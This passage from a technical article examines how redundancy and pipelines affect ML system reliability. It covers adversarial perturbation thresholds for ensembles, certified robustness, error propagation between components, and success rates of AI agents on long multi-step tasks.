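The vote's one wrong result came from a failure path that the calculation did not include. A call to Gemini failed because of a server error, so the voter required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them had left out a statement. Three of the 90 calls to Gemini failed. If that rate held in use, and Qwen failed on 43% of the substances with several statements, as it did in the test, this path alone would make the vote fail on about 1.4% of those substances. That is fourteen times the failure probability assumed for the voter, so the two-model fallback needs its own branch in the fault tree.

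As explained earlier, counting every call makes the intervals too narrow. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted a substance as failed if most of its runs failed, the intervals for the vote and the best model overlapped almost completely. The results from nine substances therefore can't show whether the vote or the best model is better.

The runs also can't show whether the weaker models fail together. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, we would expect both to fail on about three runs, and they never did. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, out of seven substances with several statements. If the failing substances were chosen at random, there would be no overlap four times out of seven.

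## Why the rules fail for attacks and disturbances with many dimensions

The calculations so far treat stress as one number that rises until something fails. This works for fog, or for a fixed noise pattern that an engineer gradually makes stronger. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and a disturbance, or perturbation, can change each of them by a different amount. It therefore has a direction as well as a size. The camera detector may fail under one perturbation of size 3 and withstand nearly all others of the same size.

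The direction of a perturbation matters most when an attacker chooses it. Engineers can bound each component's threshold on a given image by proof or search. But the smallest perturbation that defeats one detector may leave another working. In that case, the maximum rule no longer gives the threshold of the pair.

### What the component thresholds determine

Let $F_i$ be the set of perturbations that make component i fail on a given image, and let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation in $F_i$. All components receive the same perturbed image.

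A series system fails under any perturbation that belongs to at least one of these sets. The smallest perturbation in all the sets together is the smallest of the $d_i$, so the minimum rule stays exact:

$$d_{\text{series}} = \min_i d_i.$$

A parallel system fails only under a perturbation that belongs to every set. Because it belongs to $F_i$, its size is at least $d_i$, and this is true for every i. Therefore

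$$d_{\text{parallel}} \ge \max_i d_i.$$

The two sides are equal only if some perturbation of size $\max_i d_i$ defeats all the components at once. If the sets have no perturbation in common, no perturbation defeats the whole group.

The same argument covers every coherent system. When the system fails, all the components of some minimal cut set $K_j$ have failed, so the perturbation is at least as large as the largest threshold in that cut set:

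$$d_S \ge \min_j \max_{i \in K_j} d_i.$$

The general rule from the first section therefore still gives a safe lower bound, even if proved sizes replace the exact $d_i$. But it may understate what a redundant group can withstand. To claim that the group can withstand more, an engineer needs evidence about the perturbations that defeat several components together.

### Two detectors in the plane

Suppose an image has only two pixels, so a perturbation is a pair of numbers (x, y), and its size is its Euclidean length. Detector A fails once the perturbation moves the image 3 units in A's weak direction, however far it moves the image at right angles to that direction. Detector B fails after 4 units in its own weak direction.

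If the two directions are perpendicular, A fails when x ≥ 3 and B fails when y ≥ 4. The smallest perturbation that makes both fail is (3, 4), whose length is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. If the directions are the same, a perturbation of size 4 in that direction makes both fail. If they are opposite, A fails when x ≥ 3 and B fails when x ≤ −4, so no perturbation makes both fail.

For an angle θ between the weak directions, the parallel threshold is 4 as long as cos θ is at least 3/4, which means up to about 41°. Beyond that it is

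$$\frac{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2 - 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 \cos\theta}}{\sin\theta}.$$

| Angle between the weak directions | Smallest perturbation that defeats both |
|---|---|
| 0° | 4 |
| 60° | 4.2 |
| 90° | 5 |
| 120° | 7.0 |
| 180° | none |

The result also depends on how the engineer measures size. Many robustness tests use the largest change to any one pixel. By that measure, (3, 4) has size 4, so the maximum rule is exact in the perpendicular case. An attacker who changes the second pixel by 4 can also change the first by 3 without increasing the size of the attack.

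The rule can still fail under this measure. Suppose A fails when x + y ≥ 6 and B fails when x − y ≥ 8. Measured by the largest pixel change, the smallest perturbations that cause failure are (3, 3) for A and (4, −4) for B, so the thresholds are still 3 and 4. Adding the two conditions gives 2x ≥ 14, so x must be at least 7 for both to fail, and the perturbation (7, −1) makes both fail. The parallel threshold is now 7, while the rule gives 4, although the weak directions are again perpendicular.

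Separate cameras always produce the first perpendicular case, because changing A's image has no effect on B. If the attacker's total effort is the sum of the two sizes, the parallel threshold becomes 3 + 4 = 7. Efforts also add up when an attacker tampers with training data and each member of an ensemble has learned from a separate part of it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many training labels an attacker must change to flip each member's vote, whereas a worst-case count assumes that one is enough. If three members take 3, 4 and 9 changed labels to flip, an attacker must change seven labels to overturn their two-out-of-three vote, but the worst-case count gives only two.

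Structural engineers use the same geometry. They convert uncertain loads and strengths into independent standard normal variables and look for the failure point nearest the origin, called the design point. If this point is at distance β from the origin and the boundary of the failure region is almost flat, the failure probability is about Φ(−β), as Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*. For a parallel system, engineers look for the joint design point, which is the point nearest the origin at which all components fail. In the perpendicular example, this point is (3, 4).

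The failure region there is a corner, so the formula for a flat boundary overestimates the failure probability. It gives Φ(−5), or about 0.00000029, while the true probability is Φ(−3) × Φ(−4), or about 0.00000004. Moustapha and colleagues avoid approximating such corners by combining the components' margins. Gerasimov and Vořechovský map the boundary of the failure region directly, but their method works best with eight or fewer variables, far fewer than the 150,000 in an image.

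### What the combiner does to the limit

The maximum rule applies only when one working component is enough, and other combiners give weaker guarantees. Suppose proofs show that three detectors give the right answer under every perturbation up to size 2, 5 and 9 respectively.

| Combiner | Size that the three proofs guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any one report is enough | 9 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 5 |
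| Average of the scores | 2 |
| First detector that has a proof | 2 |

For the vote, the guaranteed size is the median of the three. A perturbation of up to 5 can defeat only the first detector, and the other two outvote it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this more generally for language models with discrete answers. If a strict majority of the members give the same verdict for every input within some distance, so does the vote. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct. The vote's true threshold may be higher than the median, because one perturbation has to defeat two detectors at once. With more than two possible answers, it may also have to push both detectors towards the same wrong answer.

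As the first section showed, the state of an averaging group does not follow from the states of its members. Suppose the correct class competes with two wrong ones, and two classifiers give these scores:

| | Correct class | Wrong class A | Wrong class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Second classifier | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 |

The average is right although both classifiers are wrong, so an averaging group's threshold can even be higher than the smallest perturbation that makes every member wrong.

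It can also be lower than the median. In the first section's example, scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 for a pedestrian averaged 0.4, so one confident mistake overturned two correct answers. With two detectors, one confident mistake can overturn the other detector's correct answer. An average ranks the correct class first whenever every member does, so the separate proofs guarantee its answer up to the smallest proved size, but no further.

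Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, limit the influence of one extreme member with a geometric median, the set of scores with the smallest total distance to the members' scores. With two classes this is the ordinary median, so the three detectors above would give the pedestrian 0.55, the right answer. However, one passage in the paper describes the calculation as an average of log-probabilities, a different combiner that gives the wrong answer in this example. An engineer who wants this protection should check which version the code contains.

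The last row of the table is a cascade, which tries the detectors in a fixed order and uses the first answer that comes with a proof. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a proof for one detector is not enough to guarantee the cascade's answer. Suppose the first detector has no proof for the original image, and the second has one for "pedestrian". After a small perturbation, the first detector may have a proof for "no pedestrian", and the cascade then uses that answer instead. Both proofs are correct, but neither covers the switch from one detector to the other.

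In one test on handwritten digits, a cascade reported proofs for 96% of images, but an attack designed for cascades left it correct on only 11%. Its best single member had valid proofs for 95.5%. Mangal and colleagues conclude that cascades are almost always less robust than their best single member, but their results show this in only seven of fifteen comparisons. In the other eight, the cascade under attack was correct on more images than its best member had valid proofs for. Those eight results don't show that the cascade is more robust, because a better attack might lower its accuracy further.

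They offer a weighted vote as a sound replacement. The vote's answer is proved if the proved votes for it outweigh all the unproved votes plus the proved votes for any single rival, since in the worst case every unproved member switches to that rival. In their example, three classifiers each have proofs on 50 of 100 images. If the proofs overlap so that exactly two classifiers are proved on each of 75 images, the vote is proved on those 75. A worse overlap could leave it proved on as few as 25.

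### Why random tests give no limit against an opponent

Suppose detector A receives a full-size image and fails once a perturbation moves the image 3 units in one particular direction, A's weak direction. An engineer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the image's 150,000 numbers. The noise has a length of about $\sqrt{150{,}000}$, or 390, but it typically moves the image by about 1 unit in the weak direction. The detector therefore fails with probability Φ(−3), or 0.13%. An attacker who knows the weak direction succeeds every time with a perturbation of length 3, about 1/130 the length of the noise.

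A low failure probability under random noise does not rule out a successful attack with a very small perturbation. The perturbations that defeat a detector may fill a tiny region very close to the original image. An attacker needs to find that region only once, even though 30,000 tests with random noise might all miss it.

Multiplying the camera's and the radar's failure probabilities makes no sense here either, because an attacker who can disturb both sensors' readings of a particular obstacle either has a perturbation available that defeats both or does not. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) makes a similar objection to older measures of ensemble diversity, which assume that inputs arrive independently from one distribution.

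Randomized smoothing does turn a probability into a limit, but only because the system adds the noise itself. It works as follows.

1. The system makes many noisy copies of each image, with noise of standard deviation σ on every number.
2. The model classifies each copy, and the system outputs the most common answer. Let p be the probability of that answer.
3. A perturbation of length R shifts all the copies by R. This can reduce the answer's probability from p to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma)$.
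4. The answer stays the same as long as this probability exceeds one half, which gives

$$R < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, no perturbation shorter than 1.16 can change the answer. The system estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds only at a given confidence level. Even if 100,000 samples all give the same answer, the limit is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. The limit applies only to the system with the added noise, and the noise lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

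### What certified ensembles achieve

Researchers measure such systems by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer.

Jonas and Evans tried to certify, by proof, that ensembles of small networks for recognizing handwritten digits resist attacks. They first combined separate proofs for the members. For a majority vote among five networks, this certified almost no images. Each network had learned to resist attacks on only two of the ten digits, so three of them rarely had proofs for the same image.

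They got better results by certifying the averaged networks as one large network. For changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range per pixel, a single network had a certified accuracy of 72.7%. Averaging two networks raised this to 78.1%, averaging five raised it to 85.3%, and averaging ten raised it to 85.6%.

A proof for the average also guarantees that no perturbation of that size makes every network give the same wrong answer, because the average would then give that answer too. It does not guarantee that at least one network is right, as the example with two wrong classifiers shows. The guarantee is useful for a system that rejects an image whenever its members disagree. But an attacker can force a rejection by changing one member's answer, so the members are in series for rejections. The ten-network version already rejected 9.7% of ordinary images.

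Certified accuracy can go into a fault tree if the attack is a separate event. An AND gate then joins "someone attacks" and "the image is vulnerable". For the ten averaged networks, the second event has a probability of at most 14.4% if the attacker strikes on a random image, but close to 100% if the attacker can wait for a vulnerable one.

Smoothing works with larger networks, and it too can treat a whole ensemble as one model. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, worked out when this helps. Each member has a margin, the gap between its scores for the correct class and a rival, and a gradient, which shows how that gap changes with the image. If all the scores change linearly, the threshold of an averaging group against this rival is

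$$\frac{\text{sum of the margins}}{\text{length of the sum of the gradients}}.$$

In the plane example, let the two margins be 3 and 4 and let each gradient have length 1. The average then fails at a perturbation of size 7/2 = 3.5 if the weak directions are the same, at $7/\sqrt{2}$ = 4.95 if they are perpendicular, and never if they are opposite. For curved score functions, Yang and colleagues prove upper and lower versions of this condition, and the gap between them grows with the curvature and the size of the perturbation. A good ensemble therefore needs members with large margins and gradients that point in different directions.

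Ordinary training produces little of this diversity. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for perturbations of three lengths.

| | Length 0 | Length 1.0 | Length 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| Average of three networks | 71.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |
| Average of three networks trained to differ | 72.6% | 39.5% | 30.3% |

The gain from plain averaging is smaller than it looks, because a single network trained by another method reached 23.4% at length 1.5. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that are harder to classify, training for diversity raised the averaged group's certified accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points, and only at lengths of 1.5 or more, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 55.2% to 49.8%.

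More recent methods vary the noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) adds noise to a network's weights as well as to the image, takes a vote among the noisy copies, and abstains if it can't show that the leading answer has more than half the votes. Sadig and colleagues train five networks with different amounts of noise and give more weight to those with higher certified accuracy. In one setting on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 1, their ensemble certified 20% of images, compared with 16% for an older weighted ensemble and 11% for one network.

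Sadig and colleagues did not compare their method with diversity training, which looks stronger. At best, their method certified 25% of CIFAR-10 images at length 1 and 15% at length 1.5, compared with the 39.5% and 30.3% that Yang and colleagues had reached with the same type of network. Some of the difference arises because Sadig and colleagues' single network also certified fewer images than a similar one in the earlier study.

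### Perturbations that transfer between models

A perturbation designed to defeat one model transfers if it also defeats another. In the plane example, the smallest perturbation that defeats B also defeats A if the angle between their weak directions is below about 41°. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models, transfer depends directly on how similar the models are. In its experiments, as attacks designed for an original model grew stronger, the models that best withstood them were less and less similar to the original.

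Making each member more robust can therefore make the group less robust. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that training networks to react less sharply to input changes made each network more robust, but also made perturbations transfer between them more often. In the plane example, if training raised the members' thresholds from 3 and 4 to 4 and 4.5 but changed their weak directions from perpendicular to parallel, the pair's threshold would fall from 5 to 4.5.

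Transfer tests can also overstate an ensemble's robustness. Sadig and colleagues report that attacks on CIFAR-10 that slightly changed every pixel succeeded 97% of the time against a single network and 46% of the time against their ensemble. But they designed the attacks on the single network specifically for it, while they designed the attacks on the ensemble against one member at a time. An attacker who knows the system would target the whole ensemble, so the certified figures are better evidence.

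*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weakness by counting how many perturbations of one input an attacker needs to defeat a given share of a pool of models. If one perturbation defeats the whole pool, a parallel group of those models fails. If the attacker needs a separate perturbation for each model, the models have no shared weakness within the permitted perturbation size.

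They trained three pools of digit classifiers. The first varied only the initial weights, the second also varied the training data and method, and the third varied the architecture as well. The third pool took the most perturbations to defeat. They then trained 20 varied classifiers further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single "teacher" network. Afterwards, it took substantially fewer perturbations to defeat 85% of the pool, but attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before, so testing each model by itself would have missed the change.

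They report the same tendency for language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude. An engineer who builds a redundant group from such models should therefore check whether the models had the same teacher, even if they come from different developers.

The count comes from a search that attacks all the models together, sets aside those that fail, and repeats the attack on the rest. If the search finds one perturbation that defeats a whole parallel group, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the group's threshold. If it finds none, claiming a threshold above the largest one proved for a single member still requires a proof for the whole group.

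## When one component changes another's limit

The members of a redundant group all process the same image, whereas each component in a pipeline processes the output of the one before it. The braking system's tracker receives only the detector's boxes, not the image, so the noise it can withstand depends on how far the noise has already shifted those boxes. Its failure threshold therefore depends on the detector as well, and the minimum rule can set the system's limit too high or too low.

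### Errors that add up

Suppose that at noise level s the detector places a pedestrian 0.2s metres too far to the left, and the tracker shifts the estimate another 0.1s metres left. The planner, which decides whether to brake, tolerates an error of 1.5 metres. The detector's error alone reaches that tolerance at noise level 7.5, and the tracker's alone reaches it at 15. The minimum rule therefore gives a limit of 7.5, but the two errors add up to 0.3s metres, so the system fails at 5.

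At noise 6, the detector is off by 1.2 metres and the tracker adds 0.6. Both pass their own tests, yet the pedestrian is 1.8 metres from where he should be. If all the errors grow in proportion to the noise and point the same way, the thresholds combine as

$$\frac{1}{T_S} = \frac{1}{T_1} + \frac{1}{T_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{T_n}.$$

If their errors add directly, ten components that each reach the tolerance at noise 15 would together reach it at noise 1.5. Independent random errors add up more slowly because they partly cancel. If two such errors have standard deviations of 0.2s and 0.1s, where s is the noise level, their total reaches a standard deviation of 1.5 metres at noise 6.7, which is still below the lower of the two components' individual limits.

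The mistake was to let each component use the whole 1.5-metre tolerance. If the engineer allows the detector 1 metre and the tracker half a metre, both reach their allowance at noise 5, and the minimum rule is right again. Any other split that adds up to 1.5 metres also gives a safe limit, but it may be lower than necessary. If each component gets 0.75 metres, for example, the detector reaches its allowance at noise 3.75.

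### When the tracker changes the error it receives

Splitting the tolerance works only if the tracker passes on the detector's error unchanged. Many trackers don't. If the tracker multiplies the incoming error by a factor g before adding its own, the total is (0.2g + 0.1)s metres, and the system's threshold is

$$T_S = \frac{1.5}{0.2g + 0.1}.$$

| What the tracker does with the detector's error | g | System's threshold |
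|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by five | 5 | 1.4 |
| Passes it on | 1 | 5 |
| Halves it | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Removes three quarters of it | 0.25 | 10 |
| Removes all of it | 0 | 15 |

The minimum rule gives 7.5 in every row. It is right only when the tracker happens to halve the error.

A factor of five is plausible. Suppose the tracker predicts where the pedestrian will be in one second by extending the line through two detections half a second apart. The prediction is three times the later position minus twice the earlier one. If one detection is 10 centimetres too far left and the other 10 centimetres too far right, the prediction is off by half a metre.

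In the last two rows, the tracker masks the detector's errors, so the system withstands more noise than the detector can. A tracker can do this by averaging over many frames, which removes errors that vary from frame to frame but not an error that shifts every box the same way. An engineer who measures g using random errors therefore can't apply it to a misaligned camera.

The same reasoning applies to failures that are simply right or wrong. Let the upstream component fail with probability u, and let the downstream component fail with probability a on correct input and b on wrong input. The system then fails with probability

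$$(1-u)a + ub.$$

If b is 1, this is the ordinary series formula for independent components. With u = 10% and a = 2%, the system fails on 11.8% of demands. If the downstream component corrects three fifths of the wrong inputs, b is 40% and the system fails on 5.8% of demands, less often than the upstream component alone.

Language-model agents that hand work to one another can behave in all these ways. Tunctürk and colleagues note that later agents may correct an earlier agent's mistake, leave it, or replace it with a different one. An upstream agent may also produce a wrong result that is well formed, so a format check won't catch it. A routing rule may also end a task that should have continued.

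They point out that copies of the last agent cannot correct an error they all receive from the same upstream stage. With the figures above and b = 1, a vote among three independent copies of the downstream component would lower the system's failure probability only from 11.8% to 10.1%.

### When a better component makes the system worse

As the first section showed, a system is not coherent if two errors cancel, because repairing one component can then make the system fail. In this example, this happens if the tracker's error points right instead of left. The total error is then 0.1s metres, and the system withstands noise up to 15. With a perfect tracker, it withstands noise only up to 7.5.

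Such a loss of coherence can also occur without neat cancellation. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that captions photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns them into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chooses the best match. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one stage, ran the later stages on the corrected output, and had people rate the new captions for 1,000 photographs.

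| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| The detector's words for activities | 57.1% |
| The detector's words for objects | 69.1% |
| All the detector's words | 68.0% |
| The language model's candidates | 59.3% |
| The reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| Everything | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the captions slightly more accurate but less fluent and less sensible, as in "A woman holding an office". In one photograph of a teddy bear with glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When that word was removed, the language model assigned such a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses that it produced a caption about a person.

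The overall drop, a net loss of seven satisfactory captions in 1,000, is small and could be chance if more than about a dozen captions switched between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. However, all five automatic scores in the study also fell, and the evidence from single cases such as the teddy bear doesn't depend on the average.

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found larger losses in a self-driving car system, even after retraining the later stages. One network compares the images from two cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images. Ordinary code turns the disparities into a three-dimensional map of points, and other networks find cars and pedestrians in that map. The researchers trained a new version of the disparity network with a different measure of error, retrained the detectors on its output, and tested everything on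 a public dataset of street scenes. The detection scores are average precision, where higher is better.

| | Old disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Cars, first type of detector | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second type | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first type | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second type | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The new network was better within 20 metres, where its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres its error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2, and most cars in the scenes are far away. (One caption in the paper has near and far the wrong way round, but the figures and the text agree.)

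The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, so distance doesn't explain the result for them. The detector had also trained on pedestrians further away, whose point clouds had probably become noisier, and this seems to have made it worse at recognizing near ones. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on near pedestrians, the new disparity network gave better results with both types of detector, 34.20 instead of 30.53 and 46.14 instead of 44.10. For the first type, this only returned the score to about the old system's level.

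Wu and colleagues sort such losses by splitting the downstream error into parts. Write R(w, v) for the error of downstream model w when it works on the output of upstream model v, and R* for the lowest error that any system could achieve. Let $w^\dagger$ be the best possible downstream model for v's output, and $w_H^\dagger$ the best one of the type that the engineer trains. Then

$$R(w,v) - R^* = \underbrace{R(w^\dagger,v) - R^*}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{R(w_H^\dagger,v) - R(w^\dagger,v)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(w,v) - R(w_H^\dagger,v)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

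An update to v can lower v's own error but raise any of these terms. The upstream error rises if the update makes v worse at something the downstream model needs, as with distant cars. The approximation error rises if the new output requires a more complicated downstream model than the engineer uses, and the estimation error rises if the downstream model needs more training data than it has. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss for pedestrians to one of these last two.

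When two upstream models feed one downstream model, an update can also make them less compatible, which directly affects redundant groups. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, so together they miss 0.01%. A new camera detector misses only 0.6%, but the radar misses all of those obstacles too. Joint misses are now sixty times as common, even though the camera's own miss rate fell by two fifths.

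That pair is still coherent in the strict sense. A coherent system never gets worse when a component gets better *on every demand*, but most updates fix some demands and break others. So an engineer who knows only that a new version has a lower average error can't conclude that the system will improve, even if it is coherent. The teddy bear case is more serious because the corrected word list was better on that very demand.

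Few later published tests of whole systems have measured this effect, but *MedForge-RSI* (2026) does so for a detector of fake medical images that repeatedly revises itself. In one configuration, the tenth round admitted seven changes that were each safe alone, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed the problem. Together they reversed the balance between the two kinds of error. The system then recognized 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds did not undo the change.

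### Why cut sets mislead, and how to check

Fault tree analysis assumes that the states of the components determine the state of the system. When errors add up, the system can fail while every component is within its own tolerance, so no cut set has all its components failed. When a later stage masks errors, the tree lists the detector as a cut set by itself, although many of its failures do no harm. When the detector's error would be cancelled by an error in the tracker, the system fails if the detector is wrong and the tracker is right, but a cut set can't include a working component.

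Relying on cut sets can also lead designers to focus on the wrong component. In the captioning system, correcting the reranker gained 15.8 percentage points and correcting the detector gained 10.2, although the designers had assumed that improving the detector would help most.

The way to find out is to swap a component and rerun the whole system.

1. Run the current system on a fixed set of demands and save every component's output.
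2. Replace one component with its new version. If no better version exists yet, people can correct its output by hand, as Nushi and colleagues did.
3. Rerun every later component, and retrain those that the engineers would retrain in practice.
4. Count the demands that went from wrong to right (f) and those that went from right to wrong (b).

If the swap made no real difference, f and b should be about equal. The statistic

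$$z = \frac{f-b}{\sqrt{f+b}}$$

measures how far they are from that. If a new detector fixes 40 demands and breaks 22, z is 2.3, so the improvement is probably real. The 22 broken demands still deserve a look, because the average may hide a new kind of failure, such as pedestrians who are always missed at dusk.

An engineer needs four runs to find out whether two components interact: one with both old, one with only the first replaced, one with only the second replaced, and one with both replaced. If the gain from replacing both differs from the sum of the separate gains, the components interact. Testing every pair soon becomes expensive, because ten components have 45 pairs. Correcting and rating all three stages for 1,000 photographs cost Nushi and colleagues $1,850. Even if an engineer doesn't test every pair, the exact set of changes that will go into use always needs its own run.

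The method works only if people can understand what passes between components. When one network passes another a list of a thousand unlabelled numbers, nobody can correct it by hand, so the test can only use real replacement versions of the component.

### Long chains of language-model steps

A language-model agent that writes a program or books a trip may take hundreds of steps, each of which builds on the last. The simplest model treats them as a series system. If each step fails independently with probability p and any failure ruins the task, m steps succeed with probability

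$$(1-p)^m.$$

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes ten steps 90.4% of the time but a hundred steps only 36.6% of the time. To complete a hundred steps 90.5% of the time, it needs 99.9% per-step accuracy.

Few real tasks come with a count of steps, so researchers measure length by how long a task takes a person. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, reports the "50% time horizon", the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Success then halves with every additional $T_{50}$ minutes, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

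$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time:

$$T_{80} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50} \approx 0.32\,T_{50}.$$

METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to constant risk given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizons on METR's original set of tasks as 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With constant risk, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

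This is only a loose test of the model. METR says in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* that the set had too few long tasks to put a firm upper limit on the 50% horizon. Only 14 of its 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set with 31 such tasks out of 228. METR also reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so their ratio depends entirely on the curve's steepness, and the 27-minute figure does not come from counting successes on tasks of that length.

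Even perfect data would not settle the matter, because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, 60% of tasks have a half-life of 1,000 minutes for some agent and 40% have one of 25 minutes. The risk is constant within each task, but across all tasks the 80% horizon is 23 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 264 minutes, again a ratio of 0.09. The agent tends to fail the hard tasks early, so the longer tasks it completes are mostly easy ones.

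In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-risk hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

in which k = 1 means constant risk and a smaller k means that risk falls as the task goes on. He found k to be around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon.

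The choice of curve matters far more at the success rates needed for safety work than it does at 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes has a 99% horizon of about four minutes if the risk is constant, and about 15 seconds if k is 0.6. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. An engineer who needs a limit at a 1% failure rate therefore has to measure success on short tasks instead of extending any curve from the 50% point.

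### What repeated runs reveal

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves like Hamilton's can't tell whether risk falls within a task, for the reason in the example with two half-lives. Running the agent several times on the same task does help. Suppose an agent completes a task of difficulty Z and length t with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where s is a fixed scale and k now describes the risk *within* a task. Two independent runs both succeed with probability

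$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k},$$

which is the chance that one run completes a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This holds for every difficulty, so it also holds for the average. If the risk is constant, the length at which both runs succeed half the time is therefore exactly half the single-run horizon. If the risk rises during a task, it is more than half.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of falling risk. For the five models with the longest horizons in the original release, the evidence pointed to rising risk. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's finding that the horizon at which four runs all succeed is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon. Constant risk would make it four times shorter.

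These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, most importantly that tasks of every length have the same spread of difficulty. In METR's newer data, the evidence for rising risk disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people completed while being timed. Rising risk may also mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to shorten and lengthen the same task, or score its steps one by one. Zhao lists work by Sinha and colleagues among such experiments.

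One reason to score individual steps is that an agent's earlier mistakes remain in the text it works from and may lead to more. A test that stops at the first error would miss this effect. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps until its first error and on 5% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without any error is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after an error. The higher rate matters in tasks that tolerate a few errors. If a reviewer can repair up to two, the task succeeds 92% of the time at a steady error rate of 1%, but only 56% of the time if the rate rises to 5% after the first error.

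### Voting at every step

Redundancy helps a long chain far more if the system votes after every step instead of at the end, because each vote can remove an error before it becomes the next step's input. Suppose three agents each carry out a 100-step task with a 1% error rate per step. At least two of them complete the whole task correctly only 30% of the time, compared with 37% for a single agent. If the three instead vote on each step and all continue from the winning answer, a step fails with probability 0.0003, and the task succeeds 97% of the time.

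Patel and colleagues, who work for Lyzr, a company that builds such agents, give the error probability of a vote among an odd number n of independent samples as

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With p = 5%, five samples lower the error to about 0.12%. Thirteen lower it to about one in a million, so a task of a million steps would succeed 36% of the time.

A system can do better with fewer samples by continuing only until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes, d. Take any sequence of samples in which the right answer wins with such a lead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The wrong answer now wins, and the sequence is less probable by a factor of $(p/(1-p))^d$. If only two answers are possible, m steps therefore all succeed with probability

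$$\left[1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^d\right]^{-m}.$$

The table applies this to a million steps with p = 5%.

| Lead required | Average number of samples per step | Chance that a million steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.4 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 67% |
| 6 | 6.7 | 98% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which would make very long tasks practical, but the formula assumes that samples for the same step err independently and that p is the same at every step. Patel and colleagues justify the independence assumption by giving each sample a different random seed. A different seed can change which of its likely answers a model gives, but it can't help if the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to the right one.

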